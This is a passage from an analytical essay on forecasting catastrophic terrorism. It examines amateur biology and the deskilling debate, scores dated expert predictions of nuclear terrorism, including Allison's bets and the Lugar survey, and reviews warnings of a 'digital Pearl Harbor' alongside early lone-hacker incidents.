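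### What amateurs have done

In a post that Kelly quotes, Carlson said he had been a garage biologist himself until "a little over a year ago", when he gave the space to a boat he was restoring. Most people in the movement that grew up around this time worked in groups. Enthusiasts in Boston founded the DIYbio network in 2008, and Genspace, one of the first community laboratories, opened in Brooklyn in 2010. Members pay a fee, share equipment and usually take a safety course. Typical projects include making harmless bacteria glow, identifying species from food samples, and producing art.

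The Woodrow Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, surveyed do-it-yourself biologists in 2013 and found that only a small minority worked exclusively at home. Many also had scientific training. Few amateur biologists therefore fit the image of an untrained person working alone in a garage.

Volunteers in California started the Open Insulin project in 2015 to develop a cheap, openly shared way of producing insulin. They had experienced scientists among them, public support and no reason to hide. A decade later they had still not brought an insulin to patients. This is only partial evidence about whether amateurs could make biological weapons, because a medicine has to meet standards of purity and safety that an attacker would ignore. But a lone attacker would lack the volunteers' shared equipment and could not openly ask for advice.

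No community laboratory is publicly known to have produced a biological attack or a major outbreak. This record is reassuring about the members, but a person planning mass murder would probably avoid working around curious biologists. Carlson's 2003 case for openness rested partly on that kind of informal oversight. The record fits his argument, but it would look the same if no member had ever wanted to cause harm.

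Biology as a whole has not moved into the home either. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2025) reports that, outside agriculture, people still practise biotechnology largely in a "capital-intensive, industrialized, and centralized context". It suggests that the field may be ready for change, since living things grow everywhere without factories. Carlson and others said much the same two decades earlier.

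### Whether kits and services replace skill

The remaining disagreement is about *deskilling*, the idea that better tools let people with less training do the same work. Its supporters can point to students who now use kits for procedures that once occupied doctoral researchers, and to companies that sequence, synthesise or modify DNA for a fee. Synthetic biologists, who try to make living things easier to engineer, have promoted standard genetic parts that a user could combine without understanding every detail. Undergraduates have used such parts since 2004 in iGEM, an international competition. Supporters of deskilling see tacit knowledge as a temporary barrier because companies keep turning it into products.

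Catherine Jefferson, Filippa Lentzos and Claire Marris challenged this account in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014). They called deskilling one of several "myths" in security debates, along with the beliefs that amateur biology and cheap DNA make bioterrorism easy and that non-experts could design new pathogens. They argued that policymakers had mistaken what synthetic biologists hoped to do for what people in laboratories could already do. Engineering organisms was still unreliable and required teams with different kinds of expertise. The iGEM students, for example, worked in university laboratories with experienced supervisors.

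Kathleen Vogel, who studies how scientists work, made a related case in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013). She criticised intelligence analysts for judging biological threats mainly by the spread of equipment and information, and for neglecting the experience and working relationships that make experiments succeed. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interviews with former weapons scientists led her to a similar view, and to a wider theory of why weapons programmes fail. In 2018 the two applied their argument to the gene-editing tool CRISPR, saying that a tool can simplify one step while the surrounding work still takes skill. Many commentators had described CRISPR as cheap and easy enough for almost anyone to use.

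Both sides discuss two published experiments, from 2002 and 2018, in which academic scientists reported synthesising a virus. Rees and Pinker cite the second as a possible example of dangerous knowledge, and people who fear deskilling see both as signs of where the technology is heading. Sceptics reply that the researchers were specialists with well-equipped laboratories. The papers are good evidence that experts could do the work, but weak evidence that a novice could repeat it from the published account.

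Aum's failure with biological weapons supports the sceptics' view of the past, but their view of the future is less secure, because we cannot judge from old weapons programmes how much skill a new service will replace. Supporters of the deskilling thesis often generalise too quickly from a single procedure to a whole project. A kit for one routine task may work for a beginner who could not plan the next experiment, recognise a failed one or combine the results. Cheaper tools can also increase the number of capable people without reducing the skill the work requires, if they help universities and companies train more biologists.

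By 2026 the dispute had moved from kits to advice from AI. In January Amodei warned about interactive AI help, which would substitute for the experienced colleague whom Vogel and Ouagrham-Gormley consider so important. For most of the deskilling debate, both sides argued from anecdotes, case histories and the work of trained scientists. To measure how much of the missing skill a model supplies, researchers have now begun controlled trials in which novices attempt laboratory tasks with and without AI assistance.

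## Dated probabilities from experts and commissions, 1995 to 2024

Few warnings about terrorism have had a deadline, a threshold and a stake, as the bet between Rees and Pinker did, but some experts on nuclear terrorism gave a date, a probability or both. Most of their deadlines have now passed, so we can score those forecasts. Almost all of the forecasts are about terrorists in general, and the forecasters usually had organisations such as al-Qaeda in mind. In 2013, one panel put a date on an attack by a lone actor, but that date is still about seven years away.

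### Allison's and Perry's forecasts

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former assistant secretary of defense, has made at least three forecasts of nuclear terrorism with deadlines. In April 1995 he wrote in *The Washington Post* that, without a determined programme of action, there was "every reason to anticipate acts of nuclear terrorism against American targets" before the end of the decade. Mueller includes the passage in his compilation. No such attack took place, but the forecast can't be scored numerically because Allison gave no probability.

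In his 2004 book *Nuclear Terrorism*, Allison judged that, on the current path, a nuclear terrorist attack in the next ten years was "more likely than not". Mueller quotes him as predicting an attack on America. In a 2018 article, also titled *Nuclear Terrorism*, Allison recalled predicting one somewhere in the world, which was more likely to come true. No such attack occurred anywhere in those ten years.

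Allison used a bet to show what he meant by "more likely than not", which can mean anything from 51 to 99 percent. He bet $51 of his own money against $49 from more sceptical colleagues that an act of nuclear terrorism would occur by the end of 2014. Kristof (2004), in *An American Hiroshima*, a column for *The New York Times*, described a smaller version of the bet. Allison would owe Kristof $5.10 if ten years passed without an attack, and Kristof would owe Allison $4.90 if one occurred. Both men would expect to break even if the probability of an attack were 51 percent. Kristof's own wild guess was 20 percent, which gave him an expected gain of 0.8 × $5.10 − 0.2 × $4.90, or about $3.10.

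William Perry, a former secretary of defense, was more pessimistic. Kristof reported in the same column that Perry saw an even chance of a nuclear terrorist strike within the decade, which Kristof took to mean the next six years. Scouras lists the estimate as covering the next ten years, which makes it weaker. An even chance over six years is about 11 percent a year, or 69 percent over ten years, whereas Allison's 51 percent over ten years is about 7 percent a year. No attack had occurred by either deadline. In 2016, Perry said that an attack could happen "any time now - next year or the year after", according to Fox News (2016), but that statement gives no probability.

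Allison renewed his forecast in the 2018 article, putting the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack somewhere in the world before the end of 2024 at "51 percent or higher". No such attack had occurred by that deadline either. He described the new forecast as a second toss of the same coin, covering the ten years from 2015. But he was assessing the danger as of the end of 2017, when three of those years had already passed without an attack. A 51 percent chance over the remaining seven years implies a risk of almost 10 percent a year. If the yearly risk had stayed at its 2004 level, the chance over those seven years would have been 39 percent. Allison had made a similar slip in 2006, when he repeated his ten-year judgment without shortening the period. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had quoted Mueller's complaint that this made the end date "an ever-receding target".

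Scouras collected several other estimates from the same years. In 2005 David Albright, who studies nuclear weapons programmes, put the chance of a terrorist nuclear explosion at less than 1 percent in ten years. In 2007 Richard Garwin, one of the designers of the hydrogen bomb, told Congress that the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city was 10 to 20 percent a year. Allison quoted only the 20 percent in the Belfer Center's *nuclear attack worst case reality*. Matthew Bunn, a Harvard colleague of Allison's, built a model that gave 29 percent over ten years. In 2008 Mueller put the chance of success at less than one in a million per attempt. At those odds, terrorists would have to make more than 340,000 attempts for the chance of an explosion to reach Bunn's 29 percent.

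| Forecaster | Stated chance of a nuclear attack | End of period | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry, 2004 | 50% | 2010 | 0.25 |
| Allison, 2004 | 51% | 2014 | 0.26 |
| Kristof, 2004 | 20% | 2014 | 0.04 |
| Albright, 2005 | Under 1% | 2015 | Under 0.0001 |
| Bunn, 2007 | 29% | 2017 | 0.08 |
| Garwin, 2007 | 65–89% (10–20% a year for ten years) | 2017 | 0.42–0.80 |
| Allison, 2018 | 51% | 2024 | 0.26 |

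Because no attack took place, the lowest probability has the best score, and a forecast of zero made without any thought would have beaten them all. Allison risked little under this rule, since a forecast of 51 percent scores 0.26 if nothing happens and 0.24 if a bomb goes off, while 50 percent scores 0.25 either way. Garwin gave a much higher probability and has the worst score.

### The Lugar survey

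*The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005), which produced the much-repeated figure of 29 percent, covered four kinds of attack. Lugar reported that he sent out 132 questionnaires in late 2004 and early 2005, hoping for at least 50 replies, and received 85. He chose experts whose opinions he valued, left out officials serving in the administration, and warned that the result was not a scientific poll. The respondents included Allison and Sam Nunn, the former senator with whom Lugar had written the law behind the Nunn-Lugar programme.

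In the nuclear question, Lugar asked how likely "an attack involving a nuclear explosion occurring somewhere in the world" was within ten years. An attack by a government would have counted, although 79 percent of the panel thought terrorists were more likely to carry one out. For biological and chemical weapons, he asked about a "major" terrorist attack "that inflicts numerous fatalities". The radiological question was about an attack "that affects a major portion of a city" with a dirty bomb, a device that scatters radioactive material. Lugar did not define "major" or "numerous".

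| Attack within ten years | Replies | Mean | Median | Brier score of mean | Brier score of median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 79 | 29.2% | 20% | 0.085 | 0.040 |
| Biological | 79 | 32.6% | 20% | 0.106 | 0.040 |
| Chemical | 80 | 30.5% | 15% | 0.093 | 0.023 |
| Radiological | 82 | 39.8% | 40% | 0.158 | 0.160 |

These scores assume that none of the four attacks had occurred by 2015. That is clear for three of them, but a lenient judge might count al-Qaeda in Iraq's chlorine bombs as the chemical attack, although they killed people with their blast rather than their gas. The score for that question would then rise to 0.48 for the mean and 0.72 for the median.

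The medians are lower than the means for every type of attack except radiological, because a minority gave very high answers. Four people put the chance of a nuclear attack at 100 percent. Scouras calculates that the nuclear answers had a standard deviation, a measure of their spread, of about 26 percentage points. When an event does not happen, the average of the individual Brier scores equals the square of the mean plus the square of the standard deviation. Here that is 0.292² + 0.26², or about 0.15. The panel's mean forecast scored 0.085, much better than its members' average.

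Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. The median for a chemical attack was 15 percent over five years and also 15 percent over ten, as if the second five years carried no risk. At a constant yearly risk, 15 percent over five years would be about 28 percent over ten. A few people skipped one of the two questions, but too few to explain the whole gap. The respondents probably hadn't worked from a model of how such attacks happen.

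In *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*, Allison called experts and politicians "virtually unanimous" that nuclear terrorism was a real and present danger. Nearly everyone on the survey panel agreed that the danger was real, but their estimates of its probability ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

Some later writers misreported the results. Lugar had suggested that the combined risk of some attack with a weapon of mass destruction might be as high as 70 percent over ten years, while noting that nobody could calculate it by simply combining the four averages. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024) collects references to the survey, including a headline from the Bellona Foundation, an environmental group, that announced a 70 percent chance of a nuclear terrorist act. A blog post from the Homeland Security Digital Library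 described the estimates as a 30 to 40 percent *increase* in the likelihood of an attack. *Arms Control Today* correctly reported the median of 20 percent.

The journalist Carl Bialik, whom Baxter and colleagues also quote, objected in *The Wall Street Journal* that arms experts are naturally biased towards overstating risk, since greater risk makes their expertise more valuable. The panel's other answers fit his suspicion. No member thought their country was spending too much on stopping the spread of these weapons, and about a third named the Nunn-Lugar programme or one of its aims as the top priority. But people who sincerely believe in a danger also tend to work on it and want more money spent on it, so these answers do not prove self-interest.

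### Counting new nuclear states

Lugar also asked how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons in the next ten years. The mean and median answers were both four, and only eight of the 77 experts who answered gave a number below two. The correct number was at most one. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in 2006, but it arguably shouldn't count, because it had announced in February 2005, before Lugar published the survey, that it had nuclear weapons.

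The experts' twenty-year forecasts were no better. The median forecast was six new nuclear states and the mean was 7.5, and only three of 63 experts expected fewer than two. When the period ended in 2025, North Korea was still the only candidate for a new nuclear state.

Nine countries had built nuclear weapons in the 60 years before the survey, or about 1.5 a decade, so the panel expected more than twice the historical pace. This mistake is better evidence of the panel's judgment than the lack of a nuclear attack, because the experts had past cases to learn from and could be nearly right about the number of countries, which is impossible with a single attack. The panel overestimated the risk on a question its members knew well, and may have overestimated terrorism by more, since they had less evidence about it. Still, the extra countries may all come from one error. One respondent expected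 that if Iran built a bomb, "the race will be on" for others, so anyone who was wrong about Iran would probably have been wrong about its neighbours too.

### The 2008 commission and the meaning of its forecast

In *World at Risk* (2008), the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism warned that "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency", terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. The commissioners thought a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one. Congress had set up the nine-member commission, which included Allison and was led by two former senators. Its members interviewed more than 250 officials and experts before issuing the forecast.

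The Cato Institute complained that in more than 100 pages the commissioners never explained how they had reached "more likely than not". In a later report card on the government's progress, the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) gave four reasons: terrorists were trying to get weapons of mass destruction, they had the necessary reach and organisation, the weapons suited their tactics, and the materials and technology were spreading. These are reasons to worry, but a reader could accept all four and still put the probability at 5 percent.

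Whether the forecast came true depends on what counts as a weapon of mass destruction. The commissioners focused on biological and nuclear weapons because these could kill the most people. No terrorist caused mass casualties with either before the end of 2013, so if the commissioners meant an attack of that kind, they were wrong.

US criminal law defines "weapon of mass destruction" much more broadly, to include ordinary bombs, grenades and mines. In April 2013 two brothers set off pressure-cooker bombs at the finish line of the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring more than 260. A jury convicted the surviving brother of using a weapon of mass destruction. Under this definition, the commission's forecast came true eight months before its deadline. It was also far too cautious, because terrorists somewhere in the world set off bombs almost every week.

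An intermediate definition would count any use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent, however feeble. The Maryland database records about 19 cases a year of pursuit or attempted use, so such a use was very likely within five years. If we read "more likely than not" as 51 percent, the commissioners' Brier score is 0.26 under the narrow definition and 0.24 under either of the broader ones. The scores are close even though the narrow definition describes a catastrophe and the broader ones describe frequent events.

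### A panel on lone actors

The Lugar survey and the commission covered terrorists of any kind, while the Millennium Project's *SIMAD and Lone Wolf Terrorism Prospects and Potential Strategies* deals with individuals. The project, a network of futurists, coined the term SIMAD, short for "single individual massively destructive", in 2002. Between October and December 2013, its Israeli branch ran a Delphi study, in which participants can see the group's answers and revise their own, with about 50 people who had relevant expertise.

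On average, the respondents expected a lone actor to use a weapon of mass destruction in 2033, and about half chose a year between 2020 and 2040. Most thought North America was the most likely place, and 57.5 percent of responses named biotechnology as the weapon, far more than any other choice. In effect, they were predicting that one person would succeed with biological weapons after Aum Shinrikyo, an organized group, had failed.

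The organisers defined the weapons loosely enough to include computers and means of mass "disruption", and they mentioned anthrax among the weapons that lone attackers had already used. If the anthrax letters count, and the FBI was right that Ivins acted alone, the predicted kind of attack had already happened twelve years before the forecast, but if the attack has to kill thousands, it has not happened yet.

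The participants also estimated when such an attack might kill 100,000 people. The average answer was before 2050, but half the participants answered after 2075 or never, and nobody chose a date between 2050 and 2075. A mean date must either exclude people who answered "never" or assign them an arbitrary year. The mean also doesn't show the split between people who expected the disaster within a few decades and people who hardly expected it. The same problem may affect the 2033 figure, though the answers to that question were closer together.

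Participants disagreed just as much about what share of such attacks the proposed countermeasures would prevent. Their answers ranged from 2 to 100 percent and averaged 53.5 percent. The Millennium Project cautioned that the high confidence many participants expressed was not the same as high probability.

### What two quiet decades prove

Allison argued that his lost bets had not refuted him. He gave the example of a coin weighted to land heads 51 percent of the time. One tails would tell us very little, because it happens in 49 tosses out of 100, and a second would not be remarkable either. Allison thought it would take "a lifetime of successive decades" without an attack to show statistically that his estimate was wrong.

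Allison's arithmetic is correct. If each decade had a 51 percent chance of an attack, the chance of two decades in a row without one would be 0.49 × 0.49, or 24 percent. An outcome with a one-in-four chance is not enough reason to reject a forecast. But Allison considered only whether the record disproves his estimate, and the record fits lower estimates better. A sceptic who gave each decade a 1 percent chance of an attack would have put the chance of two decades without one at 98 percent.

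| Chance of an attack per decade | Probability of one quiet decade | Probability of two quiet decades |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 49% | 24% |
| 29% | 71% | 50% |
| 1% | 99% | 98% |

Two quiet decades favour the sceptic over Allison by 98 to 24, or about four to one. A reader who initially found the two equally credible should now give the sceptic about 80 percent. One who initially found Allison ten times as credible should still prefer Allison, but only by about 2.5 to one. The sceptic's advantage would pass 20 to one after five quiet decades and 100 to one after seven, so Allison's "lifetime" is about right.

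A decade without an attack is even weaker evidence against the more moderate figure of 29 percent, favouring the sceptic's 1 percent by only 99 to 71, or 1.4 to one. A reader who gave the two figures equal weight in 2005 would have put the probability of an attack in the next ten years at about 15 percent. After ten years with no attack, this reader should have lowered the estimate for the following ten to about 13 percent. It would take nine such decades to favour the sceptic by 20 to one. The absence of a nuclear attack therefore does not refute the Lugar panel's forecast, and the count of new nuclear states is better evidence against its judgment.

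Treating Allison's estimate as a coin toss also leaves out evidence about failed attempts. Terrorists who came close to exploding a bomb would probably leave signs. A 51 percent chance of at least one attack in ten years implies an average of about 0.7 successful attacks a decade. If one serious attempt in ten succeeded, groups that already had a weapon or enough material for one would make about seven attempts a decade. Nobody has publicly reported even one. Governments may have kept some secret, and if nearly every group that got this far would succeed, there would be few failures to find. But the lack of reported near misses makes Allison's figure look less plausible than the coin tosses alone do.

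He wrote that just after September 2001, anyone willing to bet that the United States would go 16 years without another terrorist attack killing more than 100 people could have got odds of 1,000 to one. He doubted whether analysts, himself included, understood terrorism well enough to explain why no such attack had happened. His best guess was that terrorists had the motive, means and opportunity but lacked organisational capability. If he is right, a lone actor is worse placed than al-Qaeda was for any attack that requires integration, because one person has no organisation. His explanation is less reassuring about attacks that one skilled person can carry out.

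### Whether the warnings worked

Allison attached a condition to each of his first two forecasts, as Taylor's defenders later did for Taylor. In 1995 the condition was the lack of a determined programme, and in 2004 it was "the current path". In the Belfer Center article he described this as governments staying "on autopilot", doing neither more nor less than they were already doing. No government does exactly that for ten years, so on a strict reading nobody could test the forecast. Allison could have called off his bets on the ground that governments had acted, but he gladly accepted that he had lost them.

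The best evidence that the warnings worked is the Nunn-Lugar programme, under which the United States paid to secure and destroy Soviet weapons. In December 1991 Dick Cheney, then secretary of defense, said that even if the Soviets kept control of 99 percent of their nuclear weapons, as many as 250 could go missing. Twenty-five years later, according to Allison, nobody had found a loose one. Lugar reported that by 2005 the programme had helped destroy 6,624 warheads, removed every nuclear weapon from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and found peaceful work for tens of thousands of weapons scientists.

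The programme probably did prevent thefts, but it cannot explain why the forecasts of 2004 and 2005 failed. Much of its work was done before Allison, Perry and the panel gave their estimates, and they were alarmed despite knowing about it. Only later changes could have altered the odds they gave, and Allison lists many. Four summits on nuclear security between 2010 and 2016 helped to reduce the number of countries with weapons-usable material from 38 in 2009 to 24. After 2004, more than 50 civilian research reactors shut down or switched to fuel that cannot be used in a bomb.

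The most striking case is Ukraine, which still had enough nuclear material for 15 bombs in 2010 and had none by 2012. Two years later, Russia invaded Crimea and armed groups seized government buildings in eastern Ukraine. Allison argues that those groups might have had the means to make a nuclear bomb if the material had still been there. We cannot know whether any of them would have tried, but this countermeasure removed the opportunity shortly before guards might have failed to protect the material.

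The counterterrorism argument is also partly strong. American forces killed or captured most of the people behind the September 2001 attacks and left the rest struggling to survive. But as with Nunn-Lugar, the most important setback came before the forecasts, when al-Qaeda lost its Afghan camps and laboratory in 2001. Allison also thinks the wars and drone strikes created new enemies.

Allison calls the preventive measures "extraordinary" but does not claim that the warnings worked, because he thinks that North Korea's growing arsenal, the collapse of nuclear cooperation with Russia and other setbacks cancelled the measures out. "We have been running faster," he wrote, but "we have also been falling further behind." If he is right, the odds never fell, and the world was lucky for two decades. If the measures did make an attack much less likely, his 2018 figure was too high. Defenders who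 credit the safeguards for the first quiet decade will find it hard to defend his second forecast, which he made with full knowledge of them.

The 2008 commissioners have even less excuse for their forecast. Thirteen months after making it, they wrote in the report card that the risk had "continued to grow". They gave the government F grades for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack, Congress's oversight of homeland security and the training of the next generation of security experts, though they praised President Barack Obama's diplomacy on nuclear weapons. By their own account, then, the world was not acting decisively against the kind of attack they thought most likely, so the condition they attached to their forecast does not explain why that attack never came.

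Governments might have done better in the nearly four years that remained, and the commissioners had a reason to grade harshly, since low marks supported their recommendations. Some of the marks are also weak evidence about the chance of an attack. Faster vaccine production, for example, would save lives after an attack, though the commissioners argued that a good response might also deter one.

Politicians have made conditional forecasts that nobody could check. In February 2009, just after leaving office as vice president, Cheney warned of a "high probability" that terrorists would attempt a catastrophic nuclear or biological attack in the coming years. He said their success would depend on whether the Obama administration kept the Bush administration's policies. No such attack succeeded, which he could credit to the policies Obama kept, but he could also have blamed a successful attack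 on the policies Obama changed.

Forecasters can give two probabilities, one if governments act and one if they don't. Warren Buffett, an investor who refused to let his companies insure against nuclear terrorism, gave Allison an example. If the risk is 10 percent a year, the chance of at least one attack in 50 years is 99.5 percent. If governments reduce the risk to 1 percent a year, that chance falls to 39.5 percent. The probability of 20 years without an attack is 12 percent at the higher risk and 82 percent at the lower. The record therefore favours the lower risk by almost seven to one, but it doesn't show whether governments reduced the risk or it was low all along.

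### Mueller's charge and Mueller's list

In *New Year Brings Good News on Terrorism* (The National Interest, 2012), Mueller argued that experts who make alarming predictions should answer for them but almost never do. He quoted Michael Sheehan, a former New York counterterrorism official, who said that predicting the worst is always safer because exaggerators "are rarely held accountable for their nightmare scenarios". An expert who plays down a threat just before an attack may lose their career, but one who warns of an attack that never comes loses very little. Allison is a partial exception because he bet money on his forecast and published the result.

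Mueller's main example was a 2006 survey of 116 American foreign policy experts about the chance of another attack in the United States on the scale of September 2001 by the end of 2011. Nine percent called it certain, 29 percent very likely and 41 percent somewhat likely. Mueller counted all three groups as wrong, an error rate of 79 percent.

Only the minority of forecasters who called an attack "certain" were definitely wrong. Someone who says "somewhat likely" and means 60 percent expects no attack four times in ten. But the group as a whole still did badly. If "somewhat likely" means 60 percent, "very likely" 85, "somewhat unlikely" 35 and "very unlikely" 10, the average Brier score is about 0.47, nearly twice as bad as saying 50 percent every time. Those percentages are guesses at what the words meant, but any reasonable set would give a poor score.

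Mueller's compilation calls for even more caution. The version of May 2012 is a "work in progress" with no stated rule for inclusion, and Mueller invited readers of the *National Interest* article to suggest additions. People who answer an appeal from a well-known sceptic will mostly send in alarming predictions that failed. Almost all of the dozens of entries are alarming. The clearest exception is by Russell Seitz, who suggested in 2004 that the attacks of September 2001 might have been "al-Qaeda's best shot". The list shows that prominent people often gave false alarms, but it can't show how often experts in general were wrong, because nobody knows how many forecasts Mueller left out.

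Many of the entries can't be scored as forecasts. They include threats by Osama bin Laden and a US security official's remark that "any attack of any kind could occur at any time". Others can't be scored yet because the periods they cover haven't ended. In early 2005 the journalist Steve Coll asked a group of about 60 nuclear scientists and terrorism specialists which of them thought the chance of a nuclear attack on American soil in the next several decades was negligible, say below 5 percent. Three or four raised their hands. They answered in front of their colleagues, so some who thought the chance was negligible may have kept quiet.

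At least one of the warnings was reasonable. In February 2010 Dennis Blair, the director of national intelligence, told senators that al-Qaeda and its affiliates had made it a priority to attempt a large attack in the United States within six months. In May a man trained by the Pakistani Taliban left a car bomb in Times Square, New York, but it failed to explode.

Allison admits that he may have "slipped from analysis to advocacy". He says it hardly matters whether the true figure is 51 percent or 15 percent, because the consequences would be devastating and the precautions are cheap. That is a good argument for locking up nuclear material, which would be worth doing at 1 percent, but not for every precaution. Edieal Pinker, an analyst whom Baxter and colleagues quote (not the Pinker who made the bet), pointed out that most of the Lugar panel had put the chance of a nuclear attack between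 10 and 50 percent. By his calculation, the upper figure would justify spending five times as much on defence as the lower one.

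## Cyberattacks and the forecast of a digital Pearl Harbor

Forecasters were right from the start that individuals could carry out *cyberattacks*, in which somebody breaks into, damages or disables computers. In 1988 one student disrupted thousands of computers across the United States in a night, whereas no individual is known to have built a nuclear weapon. Forecasters also warned that a cyberattack would one day paralyse a country and kill many of its people. In the 35 years since those warnings began, no state, group or individual has carried out such an attack.

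### Forecasts from 1991 to 2012

In 1991 *Computers at Risk*, a National Research Council study of computer security, warned that terrorists might soon do "more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb". Its committee knew of no successful, systematic attempt to subvert America's critical computers, but it thought the country had been lucky and that its luck would soon run out. The same year Winn Schwartau, a writer on computer security, compared the danger to Japan's 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor. The Journal of Information Warfare's profile *Winn Schwartau* credits him with coining the phrase "electronic Pearl Harbor" in testimony to Congress.

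Ronald Gove, who worked for a defence contractor, applied the forecast to lone actors in 1995. He said that anyone could do a lot of damage with "a PC, a modem, a little skill and a lot of patience", according to Elon University's collection of early predictions about the internet. In 1998, members of the hacker group L0pht told a U.S. Senate hearing that a few skilled hackers could shut down communications and utilities, given enough resources. That condition makes their claim very hard to refute.

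Some people who used the Pearl Harbor comparison knew its limits. On the anniversary of the Japanese attack, Clarke (1998), the White House counterterrorism coordinator, said the two threats differed in important ways but that the phrase was useful for getting people's attention.

In July 2002 the US Naval War College and the consultancy Gartner tested the idea in a war game called Digital Pearl Harbor. Teams of experts planned attacks on telephone networks, the internet, banks and the electricity grid. *War college calls a digital Pearl Harbor doable* (Route Fifty, 2002) reports that they concluded a damaging attack was possible, but the organisers had assumed that the attackers had five years and $200 million. Craig Koerner, who taught war gaming, said attackers would not need a government's backing to have that much money. *Cyberterrorism* (Weimann, 2004), a report for the United States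 Institute of Peace, cites another news account, in which officials thought terrorists would also need "country-level intelligence". Both accounts describe a large organisation. Gove's patient amateur could not have afforded the attack, although Aum Shinrikyo could have.

Reporters disagreed about whether the exercise was alarming. Route Fifty's *A digital Pearl Harbor might not be so easy* (2002) stressed the cost, and The Register's *Mock cyberwar fails to end mock civilization* (2002) noted that the exercise did not produce the mass devastation officials had predicted. The difficulty varied by target. An analyst on the internet team said the necessary skills were "pretty minimal", while the telephone team had to do much more research.

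Clarke's *Ten Years Later* (2005), a story in *The Atlantic*, is written as a lecture from the year 2011. In it, Iran and the remnants of al-Qaeda attack American computers in 2008, stopping freight trains, shutting down nuclear power stations and freezing banks. Mueller includes the story in his compilation of terror predictions, but notes that it is "futuristic fiction". Nothing like it happened in 2008, but it would be unfair to score the story as if Clarke had given a probability. In Michigan Public's *Richard Clarke on the growing cyberwar threat* (2010), he warned, without giving a date, that a real cyberattack could blow up pipelines and cause long blackouts, and that attacks could come from another country or a lone individual.

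The best-known warning came from Leon Panetta, then secretary of defense. In *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack* (2012), he imagined attackers derailing trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminating the water of major cities and shutting down much of the power grid. He said several such attacks at once, combined with a physical attack, could amount to a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would cause "physical destruction and the loss of life". He was warning of mass casualties, but gave no number or deadline. He had nations and extremist groups in mind, so the speech doesn't show that officials expected an individual to carry out such an attack. He was also asking Congress to pass a cybersecurity bill.

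Lawson and Middleton (2019), in *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, studied 25 years of American debate and found that the comparison nearly always referred to catastrophic physical damage. Officials who used it were often vague about who would attack and offered little evidence. In C4ISRNET's *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (2019), they argued that the fixation on this scenario had left the country focused on the wrong threat when Russia interfered in the 2016 election by stealing and publishing emails.

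Weimann describes a rare forecast with a deadline, from a June 2002 survey of almost 400 computing professionals. Around two-thirds thought attacks on the computers running communications, transport or utilities were likely within twelve months. More than two years later, Weimann knew of no terrorist cyberattack on such targets. But minor intrusions were already common, so respondents who had those in mind could claim to have been right.

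### What the early sceptics got right

George Smith, an early critic of these warnings, examined the government's evidence in "An Electronic Pearl Harbor?" (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 1998). Newspapers had often repeated that hackers broke into Pentagon computers 250,000 times in 1995. Smith found that the Pentagon had received only about 500 reports, which officials had multiplied by 500 because they assumed that victims reported one intrusion in 500. An Air Force computer scientist who had investigated a famous break-in said that some of the reports described harmless probes or users' mistakes.

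Smith argued that outsiders who broke into a system would know too little about it to do serious harm. They would need help from an insider, who could do the damage more easily without them. He also thought that computer viruses had not proved useful as weapons, because they spread unpredictably and could infect the attacker's own side. He conceded that a military team might do better than bored teenagers but doubted that a government could recruit one. Several governments have built such teams, so he was wrong about that, but he was right that attackers need detailed knowledge of the target and that viruses can endanger the attacker's own side.

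Weimann's central claim was that nobody had yet recorded a case of cyberterrorism. He used the computer scientist Dorothy Denning's definition, which requires a politically motivated attack to cause violence or at least enough harm to create fear. It excludes attacks that are mainly an expensive nuisance. James Lewis, a former US technology official, made a similar point in remarks reported by OODA Loop, saying there had been more than 1,800 international terrorist attacks since he first saw the phrase "digital Pearl Harbor" in 1995, but no big headlines about cyberterrorism.

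Both men described what terrorists had done, which is weak evidence about what they could have done. Weimann knew this and warned that the next generation of terrorists would grow up with computers. But he was too confident when he wrote that outside hackers could not reach military systems kept physically separate from the internet. Within a few years, attackers had reached such systems in both the United States and Iran.

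### What individuals and small groups did

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a *worm*, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Within 24 hours it had reached an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet, according to the FBI's *The Morris Worm*. It destroyed no files but slowed many machines until they were useless. According to the University of St Andrews' *The first Internet worm (1988)*, Morris was experimenting and meant no harm, but a mistake made the worm copy itself far more often than he had intended. In 1989 the US General Accounting Office described it as the first program of its kind to spread across networks on its own. Morris was a gifted programmer whose father was a senior computer security scientist at the National Security Agency, so the case proved only that a lone expert could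 cause such disruption.

Less skilled people soon managed it too. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *War in Cyberspace* reports that in 1996 a hacker cut off a New York internet provider's 6,000 individual and nearly 1,000 business customers for most of a week, using a method that two magazines had published. The following year a young Swede jammed Miami's emergency telephone lines, and a juvenile court fined him the equivalent of $345. His attack could have led to a death, and it required neither a large budget nor an organisation.

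In February 2000 a 15-year-old near Montreal, Michael Calce, knocked the websites of Yahoo, Amazon, eBay, CNN and other large companies offline for hours at a time. He relied largely on software written by others, and said he had wanted to impress rival hackers. One widely quoted estimate put the damage at $1.2 billion, but most of that was a temporary fall in the companies' share prices. A Canadian court sentenced him to eight months in youth custody.

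Three months later a computer virus spread around the world in emails with the subject line "ILOVEYOU". According to Weimann, it reached more than 20 million people and caused billions of dollars in damage. Onel de Guzman, a former computing student in Manila, admitted twenty years later to the journalist Geoff White that he had written it. He had wanted to steal passwords so he could use the internet without paying, and said he had not expected the virus to leave the Philippines. Prosecutors had dropped the case against him because the country had no law against what he had done.

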